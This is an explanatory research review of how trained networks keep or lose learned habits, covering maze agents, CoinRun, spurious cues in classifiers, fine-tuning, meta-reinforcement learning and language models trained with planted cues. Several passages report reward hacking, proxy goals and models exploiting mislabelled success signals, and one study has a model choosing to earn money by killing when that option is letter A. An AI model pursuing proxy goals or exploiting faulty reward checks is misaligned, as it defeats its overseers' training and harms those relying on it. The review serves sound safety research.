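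Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. To test whether the mouse used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

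The researchers then calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to take the path to the cheese. The mouse often behaved as if the cheese were hidden and headed towards the top right instead, although the effect differed in a few mazes.

This resembles the outweighed habit in the invented example, because weakening one goal exposed the other. But nobody had trained this mouse not to head for the top right, since the cheese was always in that area during training. The experiment therefore shows that two goals can coexist in a network, but it doesn't show whether both survive decorrelating training.

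An edit can also miss a habit. Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" by comparing each maze with a version whose open squares reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The mouse did have a corner habit, so the edit must have missed at least some of what produced it. The cheese goal was also spread through the network. Editing all 11 channels steered the mouse only slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still.

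Mini and colleagues also studied mice trained with the cheese placed in areas of other sizes, up to 15 by 15. Mice trained with the two smallest areas never went for cheese outside the 5-by-5 corner. All the others were less likely to go for the cheese the further it was from the corner, even after allowing for its distance from the fork. Some attraction to the corner may therefore survive quite varied training, although these mice also had less practice in distant parts of the maze.

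### What the CoinRun critic valued

Langosco and colleagues examined what the CoinRun agent's critic had learned by measuring its forecasts of future reward on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. The forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also estimated how much each part of an image influenced the forecast, and found that the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

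The part of the agent that chooses moves had learned something different, since it ran on through the permeable wall and seemed weakly attracted to coins. Moving the coin and watching the agent play tests only this part. The critic might still give the wall a high value. That would be harmless while the agent only plays, because the critic doesn't choose its moves, but it could affect what the agent learns if training resumed. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent may also pursue the wrong goal when its critic has learned the right values. Their measurements come from an agent that had always found the coin at the end, so they don't show how contrary levels change a critic.

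### Classifiers that know more than they use

Image classifiers provided earlier evidence that a network can rely on one feature even when it has learned a better one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training images showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so the background was a misleading shortcut. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

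| Training images where the background matches the bird | Hardest group, ordinary backgrounds | Hardest group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network had never seen a mismatched background, and it relied heavily on backgrounds. But when the researchers removed the backgrounds, it recognized birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced images. In a separate comparison on the standard dataset, retraining only the last layer on balanced images raised accuracy on the hardest group from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped as much with typical images.

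These networks may have already learned about birds from the large collection of photographs they were first trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran another test on networks with no earlier training. Each image had a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the correct answer in training, the network got 0% of the hardest group right. By training a new last layer on the network's features, the researchers could still identify the bottom picture if it showed another digit or clothing, but they did much less well with cars and trucks. When just 1% of the training images had a digit that didn't match the correct answer, they could identify the bottom picture accurately in all three versions.

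Last-layer retraining outweighs a habit but can't remove it from the rest of the network. The earlier layers don't change, so they still compute the same background features, and only the weight on those features changes. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method could help the hardest group in medical data too, but that the networks remained susceptible to misleading features.

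### A thin layer over an old ability

Fine-tuning continues training on a narrower set of data. It can change every layer, but Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that it often adds only a small adjustment, which they call a wrapper, on top of an old ability.

In one experiment, a small network learned mainly to count the letter *a* in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so it could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding 1. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which keeps each weight change small, the network counted *a* well again when the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, but it performed worse on the new task.

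A second experiment used networks that wrote short stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some methods of suppression left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so relearning from there says little. One method brought the share down to 12%, the same as in a control network that had never trained on stories with twists:

| Network | Stories with twists before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
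|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed at the higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed at the lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed networks started level with the control and then relearned faster, as the outweighing hypothesis predicts. The individual percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories. The suppressed networks' prediction errors also support the hypothesis, falling within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison networks never reached.

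Jain and colleagues warn that later training on an apparently unrelated task could remove a wrapper by accident. That matters for safety training, which may leave unwanted behaviour active in some contexts.

### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

More recent work suggests that training can first outweigh old behaviour and, much later, erase what supported it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand into several strings with the same meaning. They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only some of these expansions (three of the six in the main experiment).

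The networks soon almost stopped producing the dropped expansions, which had made up half of their output. To test whether the networks still treated dropped and kept expansions as equivalent, the researchers replaced a kept expansion with a dropped one of the same meaning and compared the activations. The activations stayed nearly identical long after this change in output, and the networks could still use dropped expansions to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers found a similar gap when they fine-tuned a network on one of the two languages it had learned.

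The time needed to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate. The time until the underlying knowledge faded was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which is what Luo and colleagues expected if random noise in the updates gradually wears the knowledge away. If suppression takes 1,000 steps and forgetting takes 100,000 at some learning rate, then at a tenth of that rate suppression would take 10,000 steps and forgetting 10 million. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate should therefore be especially likely to leave old knowledge in place. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, made forgetting happen sooner, while holding the network close to its original weights delayed or prevented it.

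Decorrelating training might preserve a habit for even longer. The dropped expansions never appeared in Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning data, so the networks no longer needed them. But if the cheese is still in the corner in 90% of levels, going to the corner keeps earning rewards, so knowing how to get there remains useful. Knowing how to collect keys also remains useful.

There is less internal evidence on language models trained by reinforcement learning. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that one group of models relied less on misleading features as they were trained with rewards for answers that could be checked automatically. The paper's measure of this reliance fell from 39% to about 17% after 2,000 steps. This large drop doesn't show whether the models lost their old tendencies or learned others that outweighed them.

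### Is the revived habit the old one?

Retraining a network to bring back a habit can also teach it the habit from scratch. The story network that had never trained on twists wrote them in 44% of its stories after 300 steps, so ordinary learning could explain much of the rise to 69% or 81% in the other two. Only their lead over that network is evidence that some of the habit survived, and even that lead may come from retained information about what a twist is rather than a retained tendency to write one.

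Information inside a network may also have no effect on its behaviour. When the digits always matched the answer in training, some of Kirichenko and colleagues' classifiers got every image in the hardest group wrong, although their features contained enough information to get most of them right. The same could be true of information about an old habit. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' networks could interpret expansions they no longer produced. An agent that still recognizes keys may therefore have lost its habit of collecting them.

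Probes are particularly hard to interpret when researchers look for a goal instead of an object. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks can be directed towards cheese in very different ways, and that a single network may use several algorithms to do this. A probe trained on one of these algorithms could miss the others. The paper adds that the environment partly defines a goal, so the network need not contain all of it.

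Edits are better evidence that a trace can affect behaviour, but they may put a network into a state that no real input would produce. When Mini and colleagues set one activation to a large value by hand, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. This shows that the activation can influence where the mouse goes, but it doesn't tell us how often the mouse would go there without the edit.

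These objections weaken the case that the habit survives more than the case that the knowledge does. Networks clearly can stop doing something long before they lose the features behind it. Testing whether those features still promote the old behaviour requires editing them, and the main study that did so used a mouse that had not been retrained.

### Correcting a network early or late

If late correction only outweighs a habit, training on mixed levels from the start might prevent the habit from forming. The game experiments that varied the share of contrary levels don't answer this question, because they trained a new agent for each share instead of correcting an existing one. The story experiment comes somewhat closer to answering it, but its control had trained on no twists rather than on a mixture.

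Kirichenko and colleagues provide a closer comparison, also with image classifiers, which often identify an object by its texture instead of its shape. They used altered photographs in which texture was no longer a useful clue, then tested the networks on images in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

| Training | Choices based on shape |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 21.4% |
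| Ordinary photographs, then last layer retrained on altered ones | 34.0% |
| Ordinary photographs, then last layer retrained on a mixture | 30.6% |
| Mixture from the start | 34.7% |
| Altered photographs only, from the start | 81.4% |

Training on the mixture from the start was barely better than late correction. Only training entirely on altered photographs made shape dominant, and that network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 60.3% compared with 76.0%. The comparison measures the networks' choices, so it doesn't show whether those trained on a mixture had weaker internal traces of the texture habit. Retraining all the layers might have done more than retraining only the last one.

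Even a network trained on a mixture from the start may form the habit first and correct it later in the same run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, in experiments and in a simplified mathematical model, that networks can learn a misleading feature faster than the intended one early in training. Similarly, many of Elliott and colleagues' mice went through a corner-seeking phase even when about half of their levels had the cheese in a random place.

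A direct test would train one mouse on mixed levels throughout and another on corner levels before switching it to the same mixture. Once both found the cheese equally often, researchers could subtract the cheese vector from each one's activations, then measure how quickly each learned to ignore the cheese and go to the corner. If the second mouse returned to the corner more readily, correcting the habit late would have left a trace of it that mixed training from the start avoids. If the two mice behaved alike, the order of training would matter less than having trained on levels where going to the corner fails.

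## Training agents on payoffs that keep changing

The methods covered so far change an agent's weights until it stops following a particular habit. Another approach trains the agent to detect when a behaviour has stopped earning reward and try something else, with no further change to its weights. Meta-reinforcement learning does this by training a network with memory on many tasks in which different behaviours earn reward.

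The network is usually recurrent, meaning it carries some activations over from one step to the next. At each step it receives its current observation, its last action and the resulting reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as learning at two speeds. Training slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks, while the activations adapt quickly within each task and record what has worked. The memory starts empty in each new task, so an agent can do well across all of them only by quickly learning which actions are rewarded in the current one.

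In CoinRun, training on levels where the coin isn't always at the far right teaches an agent to go to the coin instead of running right. A meta-trained agent might play levels where the prize is invisible and its position changes from level to level, with several attempts at each. If it ran right and earned nothing, it would have to remember that and search elsewhere on the next attempt. Such an agent would keep the habit of running right but learn when to drop it.

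### How many failures it takes to switch

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B. One pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A success with A is four times as likely if A is the better option (0.8 / 0.2 = 4). Each success with A therefore quadruples the odds that A is better, and each failure with A divides them by 4.

If the options never swap, ten successes with A raise the odds that A is the better bet from even to 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1. Ten failures then bring the odds back to even, and an eleventh makes B the better bet.

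Now suppose the options swap with probability 0.1 after each trial. If *p* is the probability that A was better on the last trial, the probability that it is better on the next one is

0.9 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

However many successes the agent has had, A may just have become the worse option. The odds therefore level off at about 6.8 to 1, and two failures are enough to overturn them:

| Event | Odds that A was better on that trial | Odds that A will be better on the next trial |
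|---|---|---|
| Long run of successes | 27 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| First failure | 1.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Second failure | 0.38 to 1 | 0.47 to 1 |

The same calculation for other rates of reversal gives:

| Chance of a swap after each trial | Odds in favour of A after successes | Failures in a row needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000,000 to 1 (after ten) | 11 |
| 0.001 | about 750 to 1 (after a long run) | 5 |
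| 0.01 | about 74 to 1 (after a long run) | 3 |
| 0.1 | about 6.8 to 1 (after a long run) | 2 |
| 0.2 | about 3.1 to 1 (after a long run) | 1 |

This describes an ideal reasoner, but *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a recurrent network mimics the best policy for its training distribution if it is meta-trained to the optimum. The training tasks therefore determine how readily the agent drops a means, even if the trainer never considered this effect.

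The difference in behaviour can be large. Suppose A becomes the worse option for good after ten successes but still pays off 20% of the time, which interrupts the run of failures. An agent that has learned to expect fixed payoffs would stay with A for about 18 more trials on average, while one that expects a 10% chance of reversal would leave after two or three. But the second agent would do worse where payoffs are fixed, because even the better option fails twice in a row 4% of the time, and the agent would then usually switch away from it needlessly.

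### The first meta-trained agents

Two groups introduced the modern form of the method in 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 episodes of a game with two options. Each episode had new payoff rates and lasted 100 choices. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on new episodes. The network lost less reward than two standard algorithms for such games, though more than the optimal method. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance.

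In another experiment, the payoff rates changed during each episode, quickly in some and slowly in others. The network could tell which kind of episode it was in only from its own rewards, yet it gave more weight to recent outcomes when payoffs were changing quickly. It lost less reward than a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate.

Wang and colleagues also discuss a navigation experiment by Mirowski and colleagues that resembles the cheese maze. The layout stayed the same, but the goal was in a new place in each episode. An agent with memory took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits in the same episode. A network without memory didn't get faster.

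In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) let the network keep its memory over several episodes of the same task and trained it to maximize total reward over all of them. This makes exploring in the first episode worthwhile. On new mazes, successful runs averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. Occasionally the agent forgot where it had found the target and searched for it again.

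### Reversal and revaluation

Abandoning a means after its payoff changes is a harder test than finding a good means in a new task. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained networks on simulated versions of several animal and human experiments, then tested them with frozen weights. In one experiment, monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side earned juice, and the rewarded side changed from time to time.

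After one trial revealed a reversal, the network's internal activity switched to the pattern for the new arrangement. Its prediction for the other side also changed before it had received the new outcome there, as did signals in the monkeys' brains. The network had learned that when one side stops giving rewards, the other starts. An agent that only kept a running average of reward for each side would have had to learn each change separately.

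In a task with stable and volatile periods, the network also adapted faster in the volatile ones, as people do. Training had produced a learning process inside the network whose effective learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 rate used to train its weights.

Both papers by Wang and colleagues also used a two-step task to test whether the network takes a task's structure into account. In the 2016 version, the first choice leads to one of two states, and each option usually leads to a different one. Suppose the agent chooses option 1, happens to land in the state that usually follows option 2, and earns a reward there. Option 2 is then more likely to lead back to the rewarding state, but an agent that simply repeats rewarded choices would choose option 1 again. The network chose option 2, even though it was trained with a model-free method. The researchers cautioned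 that a simpler strategy could produce the same pattern, in which the network infers which state currently gives rewards and remembers the best first choice for reaching it.

A supplementary experiment to the 2018 paper tested revaluation more directly. The network moved through a fixed layout of 32 states whose rewards changed every episode. It received the list of rewards at the start and had a few steps to process it before moving. On lists it had never seen in training, it did nearly as well as possible, and better than a program that always took the shortest path to the largest reward. By this test its behaviour was goal-directed, although it was given the new values rather than having to discover them.

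Some evidence suggests that brains also learn at two speeds. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* reports an experiment in which mice chose between two options, and the better one changed repeatedly. Over many sessions, the mice improved at adjusting from trial to trial. This improvement required changes in the connections between cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, but expert mice could still adjust within a session when the researchers blocked those changes.

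### Language models that get several attempts

DeepMind later extended meta-reinforcement learning to a much larger range of games with its Adaptive Agent. Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models. A language model can use the text of its earlier attempts as memory, so it doesn't need a recurrent network.

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called Paprika and ten groups of text-based tasks that require an agent to gather information, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, attempted most training tasks 20 times each. The researchers then trained it to imitate its best attempts and to prefer them to worse ones. Training on about 22,500 attempts raised its average success rate by 47% of its original value.

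The researchers tested transfer by leaving one group of tasks out of training at a time. In one group, the model could make a total of 20 tries across several options and then had to name the one with the highest payoff. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate on this game from 42.25% to 62.25%, although the test covered only one version of the game. Training on the other groups hardly helped on Mastermind, a code-breaking game.

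Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, more directly on recovering from failure. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. A success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third.

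LaMer gives the model a reason to experiment. Suppose the model's usual strategy works on half of all tasks, and repeating it on the rest never helps. Suppose the model could instead use its first attempt to find out what works, then always succeed on the second. Under standard training on single attempts, the usual strategy would be worth 0.5 and the experiment 0. Under LaMer, the experiment would be worth 0.6, so training would favour experimenting.

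The table compares LaMer with the best standard method on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts have to run one after another. The first row shows the same model prompted to reflect on its failures, without extra training.

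| Agent | Sokoban, solved in 1 → 3 attempts | MineSweeper, solved in 1 → 3 attempts | Webshop, solved in 1 → 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to reflect | 6.4% → 12.1% | 5.5% → 9.8% | 2.7% → 3.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 41.6% → 44.1% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 73.4% → 75.2% |
| LaMer | 42.4% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 74.4% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the standard agent on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect if it uses early attempts partly to learn.

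### Do language models persist with a failing strategy?

These results also measure persistence indirectly. On its second and third attempts, the standard agent solved only 4% of the tasks it had failed on the first attempt in Sokoban, 6% in MineSweeper and 7% in Webshop. LaMer solved 23%, 54% and 66%. The comparison favours LaMer slightly, because an agent that fails more often at first has some easier tasks left to retry. But LaMer also solved more tasks in total.

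The standard agent's low rate could mean that it kept repeating itself or that the remaining tasks were too hard for it. Some evidence supports the first explanation. When Jiang and colleagues sampled several attempts at the same task, the agent with standard training varied its attempts less than the untrained model did, while LaMer preserved more of the variety. But variety alone isn't enough, since the untrained model varied its attempts most and rarely succeeded.

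Asking a model to reflect didn't help much either. In Sokoban, the untrained model solved 12.1% of puzzles within three attempts when prompted to reflect and 12.9% without the prompt. LaMer trains the reflections by rewarding those that lead to success on the next attempt. In MineSweeper, letting the model read only its reflections, and not the full record of its failed attempts, raised its success within three attempts from 74.4% to 80.5%. The researchers suggest that reflections alone give more focused guidance. The full record may also lead a model to copy its earlier moves, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

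Tajwar and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that language models can do poorly even at simple games of choosing between options with unknown payoffs. That is a failure to explore, whereas perseveration is continuing with a strategy after it has stopped working. In LaMer's tasks, the strategy that fails on the second attempt had usually failed on the first too. A direct test of perseveration would reward one strategy for a while, reverse the payoffs without warning, and count the failures before the model switches. That count could be compared with the ideal number, given how often the payoffs reverse. LaMer and Paprika used small models, so their results are a weak guide to how larger ones behave.

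### What carries over to new tasks

Meta-trained agents often cope with new objects and places in a familiar kind of task. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a version of Harlow's experiment on monkeys. In each episode, the network saw two new images, one of which always earned a reward. When tested on images it had never seen, a successful network always chose correctly from the second trial on, whatever it had chosen first. But even with the better of two network designs and the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

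LaMer's agents also did better than agents given standard training on household tasks that neither had trained on. After training on tasks such as heating or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, LaMer's agents succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for standard training. On tasks that involved moving two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. However, cooling an object in a simulated kitchen is a lot like heating one, so the cooling tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks.

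Agents have more trouble with kinds of change they didn't meet in training. In some of Wang and colleagues' 2016 experiments, the two payoff rates always added up to 1, so a failure on one option was evidence that the other paid more often. Networks trained on such games did worse when the two rates were independent. Suppose option A pays 40% of the time and option B pays 10%. A network trained on rates that add up to 1 would treat A's frequent failures as evidence for B, and might keep switching away from the better option. Similarly, training on payoffs that never reverse gives an agent no reason to learn to watch for reversals.

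Long delays also cause problems. With 10 choices among 50 options, Duan and colleagues' network did at least as well as methods designed for the task. With 500 choices, it earned 439 on average, compared with 464 for the best of those methods. The network matched that method after training on examples of the method's choices, so the difficulty was in learning from reward over such a long period. In the mazes, the agent trained on two episodes at a time. When it got five, it took slightly longer in the later ones than in the second, so it kept most of what it had learned but didn't improve further.

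The agent loses what it learned within a task when its memory is cleared. If A is the better option in 90% of training tasks, an ideal agent begins each new task with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A. With fixed payoffs in each task, one failure lowers the odds to 2.25 to 1 and a second to about 0.56 to 1. The agent then switches to B, but it tries A first again in the next task. By design, meta-training leaves the habit in place as a default that evidence can override. This is efficient if a failed attempt at A has minor consequences, but unacceptable if using A even once does serious harm.

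### Better means to the wrong end

Meta-training teaches an agent to drop means that fail, but it doesn't determine which goal the agent pursues. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese moves every time but is always yellow. It may learn to search flexibly for yellow things instead of cheese, and moving the cheese won't correct this proxy goal. Such training might even make an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous, because the agent would be better at finding another route when one is blocked.

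In 2018, Wang and colleagues simulated such a network and gave it a reward signal that measured how much better or worse than expected each result was. They then altered the signal while the network's weights stayed frozen. The network had learned to choose whichever option raised the signal, normally the one that paid, so a false boost after an option failed to pay made the network choose that option more often. Rats in an earlier experiment had responded in much the same way when researchers stimulated dopamine release after a lever failed to produce food.

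False signals of success are a similar problem in training language models. Tajwar and colleagues found that their simulated environments sometimes labelled failed attempts as successful, so they added a second check, by another language model or a program, to remove those attempts before training. Without this check, the model could have learned to exploit the errors. A model trained to keep changing its strategy until it gets a success signal has more chances to find such an error than one that gets a single attempt.

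The agent also adapts only if it can see that it is failing. In LaMer, the model receives feedback from the environment on whether it has succeeded, and a new attempt begins only after a failure. Outside such environments, a model might write a report with a serious mistake that nobody notices until months later. By then the episode is over, and the model has had no reason to change its strategy. Better memory could help if the agent eventually learned of the failure, but if a harmful means keeps appearing to succeed, an agent trained this way would keep using it.

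## Language models trained with planted misleading cues

Researchers can test whether a language model picks up a useless habit by planting a cue in its training data that predicts which choice earns the reward but isn't a reason to make that choice. During training, following the cue works as well as doing the task properly, just as running right works in CoinRun while the coin stays at the right. The researchers then change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the reward, either in a test, to see whether the model has been following the cue, or in further training, to see whether it stops.

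### A label that sets off web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions, which usually require a search, and half were mathematics problems, for which running code is more useful. In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and left the mathematics problems unchanged. The cue was a label resembling a web-index entry, a "REFERENCE" tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues affects whether a question requires a search.

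After 30 training steps, the researchers gave the agent the same mathematics problems with and without the cue. DeepMath problems are harder than those in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Cue on factual questions in training | DeepMath, search rate without → with cue | GSM8K, search rate without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
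| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Before training, the model hardly ever searched on these problems, with or without a cue, so it must have learned the habit during training.

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding programming cues, such as the header of a code notebook, to the mathematics problems. If the agent had formed a matching habit, it would have run Python on factual questions that carried the cues. But the cues raised its use of Python on those questions by at most 1.4 points more than they did for an agent trained without them.

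Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent had learned. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If training barely changed how the agent used Python, there was little new behaviour for a cue to set off. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers put programming cues on the factual questions, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

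If this explanation is right, agents could pick up more of these habits as they learn to use more tools well. However, the evidence comes from two tools paired with different kinds of questions, and a single random seed per run.

### Why the reward leaves unnecessary searches alone

The agent earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training method, GRPO, had the agent attempt each question eight times and reinforced the attempts that earned more than the group's average. If all eight attempts at a mathematics problem are correct but four include a pointless search, every attempt earns exactly the average, so training on this problem does not make searching less likely.

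Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. In the example, the four attempts with a search now earn 0.5 and the others earn 1. Attempts with a search therefore earn less than the average of 0.75, so training discourages searching. With this penalty, the cue raised the search rate by no more than 0.3 points in any test, and accuracy on mathematics stayed about the same as without cues.

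What the agent learned from the penalty is less clear. In these runs the cue never appeared on a mathematics problem during training, so the agent can't have been penalized for following it there. It may have learned that mathematics never requires a search, or it may have become reluctant to search at all. The paper reports the effect of the penalty only on mathematics problems, where both would look equally good. A test on factual questions would distinguish them, just as levels with few keys exposed the mice that had trained only on surplus keys.

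Unnecessary searches sometimes reduced accuracy. The agent trained with the answer-tag instruction solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems without the cue and 81.6% with it. If the cue had appeared on mathematics problems in training, the ordinary reward might have discouraged some of the searches even without a penalty for searching.

### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) planted a simpler cue and then tried to train away the model's reliance on it. They turned 1,266 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version of the training data the right answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. Training rewarded only correct answers in both versions.

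The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 135 new problems with the answers in varied positions. After training in which the answer was always A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, about chance, compared with about 67% after training on varied positions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems, possibly because a model that already gets nearly everything right earns the same reward on every attempt and so has little to learn from the cue.

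Some of the failing models could still do the arithmetic. In one problem, juice box B costs $5 more than box A, and box C costs $7 more than box A. Asked how much more C costs than B, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The table shows how often a failing model's reasoning supported the right answer but it chose a wrong option, as judged by another language model. The last column shows the rate after 200 further training steps with the answers in varied positions.

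| Model | Varied positions from the start | Always A | Always A, then varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 22% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

In the corrective training, the right answer was not A in about three-quarters of the problems, a much larger share of contrary cases than the mouse games required. Some models soon stopped favouring A, while others still favoured it after all 200 steps.

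GRPO may slow the correction. If a model chooses A in all its attempts at a problem, they all earn the same reward for correctness, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. With eight independent attempts per problem, a model that chooses A 99% of the time would try another letter on about 8% of problems, while one that chooses A 94% of the time would do so on about 39%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely after strongly favouring A. Its reasoning had remained sound, so the model may only have needed to start using it again.

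The habit was more persistent outside mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time after the always-A training, compared with 24% to 32% after training on varied positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B recovered least. After the corrective training, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time in two of its three runs, and Llama-3.2-3B still chose it 76% and 72% of the time in two runs.

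Mishra and colleagues also asked each model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 samples after the always-A training and in 70% after the corrective training. When killing was option B, the model never chose it, so it was choosing by letter. This looks like a context-gated habit, since the corrective training weakened it on mathematics problems but much less on other questions. But the tests outside mathematics were small, and the cue was unusually strong.

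### How many counterexamples a model needs

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that the number depends on how easily a model can extract the misleading feature compared with the intended one. They measured this by training a classifier to detect each feature and calculating how many bits it would take to communicate the correct labels with the classifier's help. A feature that the classifier learns quickly takes few bits. The ratio of the misleading feature's bits to the intended feature's bits is above 1 if the intended feature is easier to extract.

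In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The misleading feature was the presence of a 2 anywhere in the sequence. The researchers then replaced some of the training data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the intended feature.

| Intended feature | Ratio | Effect of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | about 1.3 | 0.1% of the data (200 sequences) eliminated the errors |
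| The first and last numbers match | about 0.001 | Errors persisted even when counterexamples were a large share of the data |

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned language models to recognize grammatical sentences. In one of the 20 tasks, the intended feature was a negation in the right place, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned". The misleading feature was a negation anywhere, as in the ungrammatical "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". The easier the intended feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for the model BERT and −0.67 for T5, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. If the intended feature was easier to extract than the misleading one, models could learn it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal. They also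 used models that are small by today's standards and trained them on labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

In a recent reinforcement learning study, Yang and colleagues varied how many of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were search questions. The rest served as counterexamples.

| Counterexamples among questions with the cue | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
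|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 10% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 20% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 30% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 40% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The habit almost disappeared when counterexamples made up between 20% and 30% of the questions with the cue, compared with 1% to 10% in the mouse games. But the number of counterexamples was probably much smaller than in those games. If about 500 questions carried the cue, 30% would be 150 questions, and the run was long enough to use each about twice. The sudden drop may be partly chance, because there was only one cue and one run at each share.
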